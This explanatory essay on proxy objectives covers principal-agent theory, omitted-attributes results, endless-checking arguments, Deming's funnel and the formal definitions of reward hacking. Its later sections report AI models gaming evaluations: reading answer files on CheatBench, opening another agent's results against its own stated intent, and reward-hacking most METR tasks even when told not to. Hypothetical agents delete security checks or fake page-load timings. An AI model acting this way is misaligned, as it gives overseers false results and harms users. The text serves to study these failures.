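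### Paying teachers by test scores

Economists have studied how a measured task draws effort away from an unmeasured one. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a US dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expected teachers to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear expression, which the tests did not cover.

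In the model, a worker divides effort between tasks and bears a personal cost for it. Suppose the employer can measure only one task, and can measure it perfectly. The best rate of pay for that task is then

$$p = b_1 - d\,b_2$$

where *b*₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of measured work, *b*₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work, and *d* is how much unmeasured work the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured work. If the measurement is noisy and the worker dislikes risk, the best rate is closer to zero.

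Suppose an extra hour of drilling is worth 10 to a school and an extra hour spent on creative thinking is worth 16. If each extra hour of drilling displaces half an hour of creative work, the school should pay 2 for it, not 10. If it displaces a full hour, the formula gives −6, and the school does best to offer no bonus, assuming teachers could always lower the scores if low scores paid better. If the two kinds of teaching instead support each other, so that each extra hour of drilling leads the teacher to do a quarter of an hour more creative work, the best rate rises to 14. Whether a strong incentive on a measured task does harm therefore also depends on whether that task competes with the unmeasured ones.

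Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a builder renovating a house. The owner can check whether the job finishes on time but cannot measure attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. If effort on one replaces effort on the other, any bonus for punctuality draws all the effort to punctuality, and the best contract is a fixed wage. They see a similar pattern in fast food. Franchise holders keep at least 90% of their sales revenue, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive on sales or profit. The model accounts for this because the company, unlike a franchise holder, needs its manager to look after a business whose long-term value is hard to measure. Other explanations could also fit the pattern.

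In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a fixed wage works only because they assume that people will do a certain amount of work willingly and divide it as their employer asks. The robot in the omitted-attributes theorem has no such willingness. Halving its reward for speed does not change how it divides its hours, because the split that maximises √*s* also maximises half of √*s*. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, suggest that a self-driving car may need weaker rewards for speed because cooperation with other drivers is hard to reward. Weakening the reward for speed can help only if something else in the car favours cooperation, even if it is just a rough reward.

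### Limiting the agent or changing its target

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two changes to their model can prevent the loss. One is to make the agent leave every omitted attribute exactly as it was. The person can then choose a target that equals her true utility over all the states the agent can reach, so any gain on the target is a real gain. However, the agent can no longer make worthwhile trades that involve the omitted attributes. If the shop starts with nine of its ten hours on security and the agent may not touch those nine, the agent can never reach the even split that would serve the owner best. Someone also has to identify what the agent must leave alone, and the original problem was that nobody could list it. Penalties on side effects are an attempt to protect omitted attributes without a list.

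The other change is to let the person intervene at regular intervals, either to replace the target or to switch the robot off. This does not help against the worst possible robot, which could destroy a large amount of security for a tiny gain in speed before anyone could react. The only safe choice in that case is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only as far as it must to raise a mentioned one.

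With an efficient robot, the person should target the attributes that currently give her the most utility per unit of resource. Near the starting point, any improvement in those attributes also benefits her. When the shop spends one hour on speed and nine on security, more speed work adds value at a rate of 0.5 per hour and more security work at 0.17, so she should target speed. At five hours each, the rates are equal and she should stop.

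The guarantee holds only if the agent moves little between checks. Suppose it shifts three hours from security to speed between one check and the next. The true value rises from 4.00 to a peak of 4.45, then falls to 4.38 before the next check. The loss is small, and the owner can reverse it by making security the target. With the logarithmic version and a faster agent, the loss could be very large.

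Combining the two changes guarantees the best possible outcome, though neither does alone. At each step the person names the attribute she values most at the margin and the one she values least, and the robot trades one against the other while holding everything else fixed.

All of this requires the person to see the state of every attribute, including the ones she never thought to mention, and to know how much each matters to her at the moment. It also requires that the robot not interfere with her attempts to change its target. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats unequal information as a separate source of misalignment that can remain even when the objective is correct. For example, an agent that has deleted a check knows something that its owner may not find out for months. She could inspect every edit, but *Governing AI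 Agents* (2025), a work of legal scholarship, describes how close control of an agent generally undermines the point of delegating.

### How people fill the gaps

Human employers face the same difficulty and mostly manage despite it. No contract covers every eventuality. Even an agreement to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield collect the reasons economists and lawyers have given for these gaps. People cannot foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and some terms would be useless because no court could verify compliance. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, expecting to settle the matter when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI designers leave gaps in their reward functions for much the same reasons, and that such gaps are routine rather than a sign of careless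 work.

In an example from earlier work on AI safety, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and is rewarded only for the boxes it carries. Later somebody puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over. A human worker paid by the box would walk round the vase, even if her contract didn't mention vases. Her contract includes *implied terms*, which are unwritten obligations that come from law and custom. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it, lose her job, or feel ashamed.

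A worker carrying boxes past a vase can predict, even in a new situation, what the people around her would condemn. It would be hard to replace this ability with a rule such as "never break vases". If the boxes hold equipment for badly injured patients, most people would want her to ignore the vase, but they might not want this if the vase is sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that building a community's particular norms into a machine would be as impossible as writing a complete contract.

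A machine that filled gaps in the same way would need that ability and would also have to count predicted condemnation against an action when choosing what to do. People are deterred partly by outside penalties, through courts and lost business, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that such penalties transfer easily to machines. They see more promise in an analogue of guilt, in which the system assigns a loss to any action it predicts people would judge wrongful. Guilt is useful because people can feel it just by imagining how others would judge them. A system that expected a loss only when someone was likely to find out would have no reason to avoid harm it could hide.

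### Knowing a norm and acting on it

In 2018, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treated the prediction of human norms as a tool that researchers still had to build. Since then, language models have learned from large amounts of human writing, including code reviews, employment disputes and complaints about careless builders. If asked whether a developer may delete a payment check to save 200 milliseconds, a current model will very probably object. One can argue from this that the model already has the considerations that the target leaves out, such as the security that the owner didn't mention in her instruction.

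The argument is stronger than it may look, because such a model learns habits as well as facts. Competent developers leave payment checks in place, and a model trained to continue their text will tend to do the same. The model also receives the owner's request as a sentence to interpret, whereas the theorem assumes that the robot receives a function to maximise and has no other connection to her wishes. That assumption fails if the agent gives security any weight of its own.

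Even a partial weight can help a lot. Suppose the agent divides the ten hours to maximise √*s* + *w*√*r*, where *w* = 1 would match the owner's priorities.

| Weight on security | Hours on security | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.46 |
| 0.33 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 1 | 5 | 4.47 |

If the target gives payment security a third of the right weight, the page is worth as much as it was with one hour of speed work. With half the right weight, the owner gets 95% of the best possible value. If the weight is zero, the result is the same however much the agent knows about payment security.

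So the objection depends on what sets the weight, and a model's answers to questions about norms are weak evidence of that. Reinforcement learning on load time rewards an edit that removes the check, whether or not the model could explain the danger. Such training could weaken the model's habit of acting on that knowledge without removing the knowledge itself. The problem is different when an agent works in a loop that keeps every faster version. The agent's concern for security affects which edits it proposes, but the rule for keeping them does not include security, just as the rule in the Shopify loop allowed ugly hacks.

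A developer could penalise actions that a model predicts people would condemn, along the lines that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose. This brings the missing considerations into the target to the extent that the predictions are accurate. But the predictor then becomes part of the proxy, and a system that searches hard enough will find harmful edits that the predictor wrongly rates as acceptable.

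Relying on a model's knowledge of norms is therefore most justified when an agent works from a plain request and no score selects its behaviour. It is much less justified when a score determines which edits are kept or which habits training reinforces. In those cases, the omitted-attributes theorem is still a reasonable guide to the direction of the pressure, though not to how far the behaviour will shift.

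General knowledge also leaves out the details of a particular person's situation. A model may know that customers dislike wrong prices without knowing that this owner changes hers every morning and has promised a supplier never to undercut him, and more human text would not supply those facts. Russell has since proposed building machines that remain uncertain about what people want, which he expects to make them more deferential. An agent unsure whether yesterday's prices were still acceptable would have a reason to ask her before using them.

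## Why correcting a flaw may have no stopping point

An agent that is unsure whether it has finished a job has a reason to keep working. This could undermine an obvious precaution against over-optimisation, which is to set a target that the agent can reach. An agent told to make a page load in under 2.5 seconds, rather than "as fast as possible", seems to be finished as soon as the page loads in 2.4. A well-known argument in AI safety concludes that a capable enough agent would carry on anyway.

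### The argument from residual doubt

The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to verify that there really are 32 and that each meets the specification. It can then run a second batch of tests and a third, each less useful than the one before. If testing has no downside for the agent and no other action is more valuable to it, it keeps testing and keeps acquiring resources to test with.

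Yudkowsky makes the same point in MIRI's *AI Alignment*, an abridged transcript of a talk he gave at Stanford University. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on aligning advanced AI.) His example is the enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia*, which Mickey Mouse sets to work filling a cauldron. The broom's score is

$$U = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the cauldron is full} \\ 0 & \text{if the cauldron is empty} \end{cases}$$

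Nate Soares's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, published by MIRI, retells the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which an enchanted broom is told to fill a cauldron. The broom gets no reward for extra water, but it keeps pouring because it can always do something to make it slightly more probable that the cauldron is full. The cauldron might have a leak, for example, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. The broom also builds more brooms in case something happens to the first.

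Both stories rely on five premises:

1. The agent's goal counts only whether the flaw is gone.
2. The agent is never completely certain that it is gone.
3. Some further action would make this more probable.
4. Costs to anything else do not count.
5. The agent takes whichever action has the highest expected score.

If an agent scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, its expected score is its probability of success. Raising that probability from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.009 to the expected score, so the agent will accept any penalty of less than 0.009 to do so. The next step, to 99.99%, adds 0.0009. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, so an agent that counts no penalty for acting always acts again.

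Mickey would stop much sooner, because Soares gives him a score of −10 for a flooded workshop. If one more bucket raises the probability of a full cauldron from 99% to 99.9% but has a 1% chance of causing a flood, the flood risk lowers his expected score by 0.1, about eleven times as much as the higher chance of a full cauldron raises it.

The shop's page shows how doubt can turn a limited target back into an unlimited one. Suppose the agent's goal is to get the true load time under 2.5 seconds, and its estimate of that time has an error with a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds. At an estimated 2.4 seconds, it is only 69% sure it has succeeded. Cutting the estimate to 2.2 makes it 93% sure, and the owner might well want that margin. Going from 2.0 to 1.8 only raises its confidence from 99.4% to 99.98%, but the agent still values that gain and will delete the payment check if there is no other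 way to get it.

### Charging the agent for its effort

Bostrom's argument applies only if the agent loses nothing it values by testing more. Even a tiny loss from each check would make it stop. Suppose the agent starts out 99% sure, and each check removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. If each check loses it 0.001 in value, it makes the first check, which is worth 0.009, and skips the second, which is worth 0.0009. If each check loses it only 0.000001, it stops after four. All possible checks together are worth at most 0.01, because the agent starts with only 1% doubt.

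In *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, a forum thread about the paperclip agent, one commenter proposes penalising the agent for the resources used by it and by any agents it builds to act for it. Another suggests telling the agent to make 32 paperclips and halt as quickly as possible, so that delay counts against it.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow warns against assuming that a very intelligent agent would find such costs negligible. Gallow argues that a cost is something an agent does not want, so a claim that its costs are low is a claim about its desires. Bostrom himself holds that we can infer little about an agent's desires from its intelligence. By the same reasoning, we cannot assume that the agent minds the cost either. For example, the developer pays for the agent's electricity, but this expense is a cost to the agent only if its goal includes the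 bill.

A penalty for effort can stop the agent from checking without preventing the damage. Deleting the payment check takes one short edit, and a penalty of 0.001 will not deter an agent that gains 0.006 from it. The penalty would have to reflect what the owner could lose, which brings back the difficulty of listing everything she cares about.

Another fix is to have the agent stop once it is, say, 99% sure. The thread's puzzle is whether the agent might keep going because it can't be certain that it is 99% sure. It can stop without that certainty, because the rule only requires it to *be* 99% sure. A program that halts when a stored number passes 0.99 will halt whether or not it has any belief about that number. Commenters raise a more serious problem. An agent able to rewrite its own code might remove the rule if it still maximises in every other respect. Stopping at a good-enough result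 is a simple form of satisficing, and making it stable is a separate design problem.

One commenter expects the machine's main doubt to change before any of this matters. After a few photographs of its paperclips, it would mostly be unsure whether they were what the user meant, and a half-decent implementation would ask. Another commenter replies that it would ask and then do other things as well, since something could always raise its confidence a little further. That reply is right if only the probability of success counts, because asking the user resolves one doubt and leaves the others.

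### Goals with a narrow scope

Limiting the number of paperclips an agent must make does not help, because thirty-two is already a very modest goal. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, suggests that short time horizons, risk aversion and goals that are easy to fulfil would make an agent less inclined to amass resources. Time limits look the most promising of these, but their wording matters.

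Gallow considers an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to hoard resources or develop new technology, because that would delay the milk. This is correct until the milk arrives. Afterwards, the agent might still doubt that it had delivered the right thing. Since late milk serves its goal better than no milk, it would have a reason to check and keep checking.

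A goal with a deadline, such as "Deliver the milk in the next ten minutes", is safer than one without. After ten minutes, the agent can no longer affect whether it succeeded, though an agent that distrusted its clock might continue for a while. But a deadline limits only how long an agent acts. If the owner wants the page to load in under 2.5 seconds by six o'clock, the agent has no reason to change the page after six, but it can still delete the payment check before then to make the page load faster.

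Goals that repeat can also restrain an agent. Suppose it must make ten million paperclips every year. Seizing a country's factories to recount this year's output might provoke people to shut the agent down, which would end its production for all later years. After thousands of recounts, a remaining error is surely less likely than a shutdown. The agent therefore has a good reason to avoid drastic steps, although harmless recounts that use few resources would still be worth making.

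This reply depends on the claim that further action does not always make success more likely, which is also true of ordinary jobs. Suppose the shop's agent is 99.9% sure that the page is fast enough. Another edit would remove nine tenths of the remaining doubt but has a one in 500 chance of introducing a bug that makes the page slow. The edit would add 0.0009 to the probability of success and subtract about 0.002, so even an agent that cares only about speed should leave the page alone. It could still keep timing the page, because timing doesn't change it. Remaining doubt therefore gives the agent more reason to check endlessly than to correct endlessly, and checking harms other people mainly through the resources it uses.

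Gallow's formal results support part of the argument. He asks what a perfectly rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. He finds that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, roughly as the broom is, but not towards acquiring resources. He grants Bostrom the assumption of random desires for the sake of argument, but doubts that training a system for a particular task would produce them.

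### Whether trained systems have such goals

Yudkowsky expects advanced agents to maximise a score because inconsistent preferences are wasteful. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose will pay for car rides in a circle. He argues that an agent advanced enough to avoid all such waste will behave as if it had a consistent utility function.

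Even if this is right, it supports only the premise that the agent maximises something. An agent that checks its paperclips once and then stops is also maximising a utility function if that function includes a small penalty for effort. Consistency does not require an agent to pursue a single goal regardless of the drawbacks. Gallow adds that plenty of technology performs tasks without wanting anything, and asks why smarter technology should be different. Soares worries that a system with a modest overall goal may contain subprocesses that pursue open-ended goals of their own, such as optimising the system's memory use.

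Current language models offer some indirect evidence. Many developers train models to write out their reasoning before they answer, and these models often go back over earlier work. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, studied four openly available models on competition mathematics, using GPT-5 to classify each step. Often, around a third of the steps were reflections on the model's own reasoning. Many of these rechecked an earlier result, and 85–95% of the rechecks confirmed it.

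Those percentages alone do not show that the checks were wasteful, because a check that finds an error one time in ten may still be worth making. Stronger evidence is that all four models did the most checking on the easiest of the four sets of problems. An agent trying to reduce its doubt would check most where it was most likely to be wrong. Long and colleagues also built a system that discourages a recheck when similar ones have rarely found errors. It cut the length of the models' output by up to 20% while keeping their accuracy about the same.

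Models can also keep reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) asked five models for trial answers partway through their reasoning, and found that 41–52% of the reasoning came after the trial answer first matched the final one. But on graph problems, *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026) found that models seldom wrote much after stating a correct answer, though they spent a substantial part of their reasoning on checks. The two results are compatible because a model may be able to give its answer on request long before it writes the answer down.

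A model that keeps reasoning after reaching the right answer can end up with a wrong one. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) interrupted models after each reasoning step and made them answer immediately. They then measured the share of questions on which a model had the right answer at some point but finished with a wrong one. On questions about images and diagrams, the share ranged from about 4% for one model on a fairly easy benchmark to 23% for another on hard visual mathematics. Most of these reversals came from logical errors or misreading the image, and few came from calculation errors.

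These figures probably overstate how much a better stopping rule could recover. A model that makes several guesses is counted as correct if any of them happens to be right, and only someone who knows the answer can tell when to stop it. Caldarella and colleagues argue that luck isn't the main explanation, because reversals were about twice as common on open-ended questions as on multiple-choice ones, where lucky guesses are easier, but the open-ended questions may also have been harder. The cause is also unclear in *Know When to Stop* (2026), which examined 960 attempts by a small model at competition problems and found more recalculation and self-contradiction in wrong attempts than in right ones of similar length. The extra checking may have caused the errors, or it may have been a sign that the attempt was already failing.

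All of these models eventually stop, but how much they check is poorly matched to how uncertain they are. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites work showing that models have internal signals of whether an answer is correct but do not reliably use them to stop. This looks more like a habit reinforced by training than the behaviour of Bostrom's agent, which would stop at once if checking had any real downside for it. The studies mostly test small models, on mathematics and visual puzzles, so they provide little evidence about what larger agents do over days of work.

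### Correcting flaws that are not there

Correcting flaws can also do harm when the system's measure matches the owner's goal perfectly. Suppose the shop's program has 1,000 lines, 10 of them flawed, and the agent has been told to deliver a program without flaws, which is exactly what the owner wants. The agent's detector finds 90% of the flawed lines and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones.

| | Lines | Flagged |
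|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 10 | 9 |
| Sound | 990 | 49.5 |

If the agent rewrites every line it flags, it makes 9 real corrections and about 50 needless ones, so only 15% of its edits fix anything. Sound lines outnumber flawed ones 99 to 1, so a small error rate on them produces most of the flags, even though the detector seems quite accurate.

Whether this does harm depends on how often a needless edit breaks something. If every real correction works, the number of flaws stays the same when about 18% of the needless edits introduce a new flaw. At 10%, a first pass cuts the number of flaws from 10 to about 6, but later passes get it no lower than about 5.5, and each one rewrites another 50 sound lines. At 20%, the first pass leaves the program with slightly more flaws than it had before. Needless edits also take time to review, even when they break nothing.

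The proportion of useful edits falls as an agent fixes more flaws. A detector that catches 90% of flaws and wrongly flags 5% of sound lines would flag about 50 sound lines in a 1,000-line program with one flaw left, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be right. An agent that runs until its detector flags nothing would almost never stop, because even 1,000 sound lines would produce about 50 flags.

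Language models make this kind of error. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with one correct and one faulty solution, and asked whether the code met its stated requirement. The models often rejected correct code, and did so more often when the instructions also asked for an explanation and a repair, although many people expect such requests to make a model more careful. This may be partly because the longest prompt asked for a repair only if the model answered "no", which could lead the model to look for something to repair.

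Half of the programs in that test were faulty. The proportion is much lower in working software, so the same rate of false rejection would produce far more needless corrections for every real one. Jin and Chen propose running the original code and the model's repair through the same tests, so a reviewer can see whether the repair was necessary. A coding model can also be overeager when it fixes a real bug, rewriting more of the program than the bug required.

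### Correcting noise

Correcting random deviations can do harm even when they are detected perfectly. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming demonstrated this with a funnel. In the Deming Institute's description, someone drops marbles through the funnel onto a sheet of paper, trying to get them to come to rest as close as possible to a target. The marbles scatter even if the funnel never moves. The measure leaves nothing out, because the goal is to minimise the distance being measured.

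Quality America's *Tampering Effects and Diagnosis* quotes Deming's four rules for aiming a funnel that drops marbles at a target. The first leaves the funnel fixed over the target. The second moves the funnel after every drop by the full amount of the error, in the opposite direction. If a marble stops three centimetres to the left, the funnel moves three centimetres to the right. This makes the scatter worse, because the next marble's own random error is combined with a correction for the last one's.

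To see how much worse, let *x* be a marble's distance from the target, *m* the funnel's distance from it, and *e* the random scatter, which averages zero and has variance *σ*². Each marble's scatter is independent of the others. After every drop, the person corrects a fraction *k* of the error:

$$x_t = m_t + e_t, \qquad m_{t+1} = m_t - k x_t = (1-k)\,m_t - k e_t$$

Once the process has settled down, the funnel's position has the same variance *M* from one drop to the next. Its current position is independent of the next marble's scatter, so the variances add:

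$$M = (1-k)^2 M + k^2\sigma^2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad M = \frac{k\sigma^2}{2-k}$$

The marble's variance is the funnel's variance plus the scatter:

$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \sigma^2 + \frac{k\sigma^2}{2-k} = \frac{2\sigma^2}{2-k}$$

| Fraction corrected, *k* | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 *σ*² | 1.00 *σ* |
| 0.2 | 1.11 *σ*² | 1.05 *σ* |
| 0.5 | 1.33 *σ*² | 1.15 *σ* |
| 1 | 2.00 *σ*² | 1.41 *σ* |
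| 1.5 | 4.00 *σ*² | 2.00 *σ* |

Full correction doubles the variance. At *k* = 2 and above, the scatter grows without limit. Correcting a small fraction of each error does little harm, but if the funnel was already on target, every correction does some. Deming called this kind of adjustment "tampering". His fourth rule, which places the funnel over the spot where the last marble stopped, is even worse. Reshef notes in *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement* that it carries the marbles further and further from the target. An agent that treats its own latest version as the new standard follows much the same rule.

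People given a similar task make the same mistake. In the Deming Institute's *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation (Experiment)*, volunteers fired a catapult, aiming for a distance of 80 inches. Their shots varied most when they could adjust the catapult freely, and less when they were not allowed to. This was a single classroom-style demonstration, but its result is consistent with the formula.

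The shop's agent may tamper in only one direction, whereas adjustments to the funnel go both ways. Suppose the page's true load time is 2.4 seconds, and individual readings vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds. About 31% of readings will exceed the 2.5-second target, and there is a more than 97% chance that at least one reading in ten will. If the agent removes something from the page after every slow reading and restores nothing after a fast one, its cuts will accumulate even though the page met the target from the start.

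Strong correction is right when the deviation is real and will last. Suppose someone knocks the funnel ten centimetres off target. On average, correcting a fifth of each error leaves the funnel about three centimetres off after five drops, while full correction removes the offset after one. *Deming's Funnel Problem* recommends dropping a number of marbles without moving the funnel, if there is time, then correcting once by their average error. With 25 marbles, the variance of later drops is only 4% above *σ*², because most of the scatter has averaged out of the correction.

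The best strength also depends on whether the process drifts. Suppose the funnel shifts by a small random amount after every drop, with variance *τ*². If *q* = *τ*²/*σ*² is the ratio of drift to scatter, adding the drift to the calculation above and minimising the variance gives

$$k = \frac{\sqrt{q^2 + 4q} - q}{2}$$

The best correction is about 10% of each error when the drift has a hundredth of the scatter's variance, 62% when the two variances are equal, and 99% when the drift has a hundred times the scatter's variance. Leaving a drifting funnel alone is also a mistake. Even in the first case, the variance after 1,000 drops would be about 11*σ*² without correction, compared with 1.1*σ*² with a 10% correction after each drop.

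In *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, Macgregor (1990) makes this objection to careless use of Deming's lesson. He accepts that active control can increase variance, but says the conditions for this are uncommon in the continuous process industries, where engineers have used such control with excellent results for decades. In the shop, the right response depends on why a reading was slow. If the server was briefly busy, the agent should do nothing. If somebody uploaded an enormous banner, the delay will last until the agent shrinks it, and a cautious 10% reduction would keep customers waiting unnecessarily. The agent can usually find out which happened by timing the page several more times.

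A thermostat or a short script can react to noise, and a simple code checker can flag correct lines as faulty, so neither mistake requires a maximiser. A maximiser would avoid both if it had accurate probabilities and its goal counted the harm from needless changes. Residual doubt keeps a system correcting only if the system is a maximiser, or close to one, and its goal leaves out nearly every drawback of further action. Better information helps less with this problem, because it reduces the system's doubt without removing it.

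## Reward hacking as a high score without the intended result

An agent that deletes the payment check makes the shop's page faster, but it could also improve its score without speeding up the page. For instance, it might detect when Lighthouse is timing the page and serve a nearly blank version, while customers still wait six seconds. This is *reward hacking*, which means scoring highly on the proxy without achieving the intended result.

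### Proxies that leave room for harm

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether any proxy is safe to optimise. A *policy* is a system's rule for choosing its actions, which may involve chance, and *J*(*π*) is the total reward that policy *π* earns on average. Two reward functions are *hackable* if some change of policy, from *π* to *π′*, raises one and lowers the other:

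$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy and a true goal form an unhackable pair if no change in policy can improve the proxy score while making the result worse for the true goal.

For example, a robot might clean a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, the robot scores more by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner gets less. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, meaning that a higher score never leaves the owner worse off. To raise its score, the robot must clean at least one more room that counts, and that room is worth as much as the kitchen, the only room omitted.

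This holds only while the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. Suppose it can also act at random, and it switches from always cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the attic half the time. The proxy rises from 0 to 0.5, while the true reward falls from 1 to 0.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, any pair of rewards can be hacked in this way unless one is *trivial* (it rates every policy the same) or the two are *equivalent* (they rank all policies in the same order).

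The proof is short if the system may choose at random, at the start, which of two policies to follow throughout. Suppose a non-trivial pair of rewards is unhackable. Then some policy is best under both rewards and some policy is worst under both, and varying the probability of choosing the best one gives every level of reward in between. Suppose another policy earns as much on the proxy as a mixture with a 30% chance of the best policy, but as much on the true reward as a mixture with a 70% chance. The 50% mixture then beats that policy on the proxy and loses to it on the true reward, which contradicts the assumption that the pair is unhackable. The two percentages must therefore match for every policy, so both rewards rank all policies alike.

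The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only policies that leave very little to chance, because both sets contain a continuous range of policies. But if the set is finite and contains at least two policies that behave differently, every true reward has some non-trivial, unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to it. The cleaning robot without randomness was an example. Such a proxy isn't guaranteed to be useful, since it might distinguish very few of the policies that matter to the owner.

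These results rule out a guarantee of safety, but they don't show that harm will occur. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies wrongly, including a pair that no training process would ever reach. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict and say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". In experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, practically all of the randomly blended proxies were hackable in this sense, but over-optimisation occurred in only about a fifth of cases.

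*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes that a policy is reward hacking when it has been optimised for a proxy that correlates with the true reward, but earns a lower true reward than the policy it started from. In the example of the ten hours, a shop that starts with one hour on speed would not meet this definition until it spent more than nine hours on speed. Even then, all of those hours would go into honest work on a faster page. Neither definition depends on how a policy earned its score, which is what makes something a hack in ordinary usage.

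### Where the boundaries blur

Over-optimisation depends on how far someone pushes a proxy, whereas an agent can hack a score on its first attempt. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a case that could be either. OpenAI trained a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" persona, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those scores mentioned creatures more often, OpenAI used their outputs to train further models, and several versions of ChatGPT ended up mentioning goblins excessively. An occasional goblin may be just the playfulness that OpenAI wanted, so training could have made real improvements at first and then gone too far. Later mentions of goblins raised the score for personality without adding any personality, but there is no obvious point at which over-optimisation became reward hacking.

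An honest error does not raise the agent's score, whereas in reward hacking the shortcut produces the score. A bug that makes the shop display wrong prices, for example, does not change its load time. A classifier trained to find pneumonia in X-rays is a less clear case. It learned to recognise which hospital had taken the scan, and because some hospitals had more pneumonia cases, it scored well until it was given unfamiliar scans. This fits the definition of reward hacking, which does not require intent. But the classifier had no concept of a test it could cheat, and one could equally say that it was mistaken about what pneumonia looks like.

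Overeagerness, in which an agent exceeds its permission while pursuing the user's goal, can look identical to reward hacking from the outside. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses a test in which a model must promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that would let it complete its coding task. A model that breaks the promise may deliver working code. It was overeager if it broke the promise to help the user, but closer to reward hacking if it did so because automatic tests would score the code, even if the code is the same in both cases.

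The intended result is also sometimes unclear. CheatBench, a test by the Center for AI Safety, gives the model access to a file containing the answer and does not expressly forbid using it. Channel 24's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ* reports that OpenAI's Astra cheated in 48.2% of these tests, the lowest rate of any model, and Grok 4.6 in 81.5%. Some users would call reading the file resourceful. One run by Anthropic's Opus is harder to defend. After failing seven times to design a protein, the model wrote that it should not look at or copy another agent's results, and then opened the file.

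Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a very different figure from another test, in which the security company Gray Swan found reward hacking in only 0.8% of results for GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 scenarios. The tests used different model versions, and the newer one may behave better. Even so, a reward-hacking rate means little without a description of what the model was tempted to do and what counted as cheating.

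### Telling a model not to cheat

If models hacked because they misunderstood the task, a clearer request should stop them. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tried several requests in June 2025 for *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. Rogero reproduces the results:

| Prompt | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 80% |
| Asked the model to keep to the approach that the task's author had in mind | 95% |
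| Asked it not to cheat | 80% |
| Asked it not to engage in reward hacking | 70% |
| Said the work would help Alzheimer's researchers and asked for no shortcuts | 70% |

The differences between the prompts may not mean much. Rogero gives no sample size, but if each prompt had 20 attempts, 80% and 70% would be 16 and 14 hacks, a difference that could easily be chance. Even the gap between 95% and 70% would be inconclusive. The table is therefore much better evidence that none of these requests came close to solving the problem than that asking for intended methods backfires, since the model still hacked in most attempts under every prompt.

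This has at least two possible explanations. Training may have made certain shortcuts so likely that a sentence in the prompt barely affects them, just as a model can describe a norm without following it. Or the model may not have classified its shortcut as cheating. A benchmark study by Thaman, cited by Rogero, gives some support to the second explanation. The model wrote out a rationale in 72% of the reward hacking episodes the study recorded, and Thaman suggests that models often present an exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

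METR's experiment used models that are now well over a year old, so its percentages don't indicate current rates. In early 2026, METR found that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, also tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of another test, MirrorCode.

### Habits and the wish for reward

The AI researcher Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". If a robot gets a reward for picking up rubbish, training strengthens whatever inside it recognises rubbish, seeks it out and puts it away. The robot need not know that a reward exists. Turner therefore disputes the idea that a model which cheats against instructions wants the reward more than it wants to obey.

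Turner concludes that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value their reward signal intrinsically and above all else, and that a reward changes the network that receives it rather than expressing how good an outcome is. On this view, the *CoastRunners* boat acquired a habit of circling without coming to value points.

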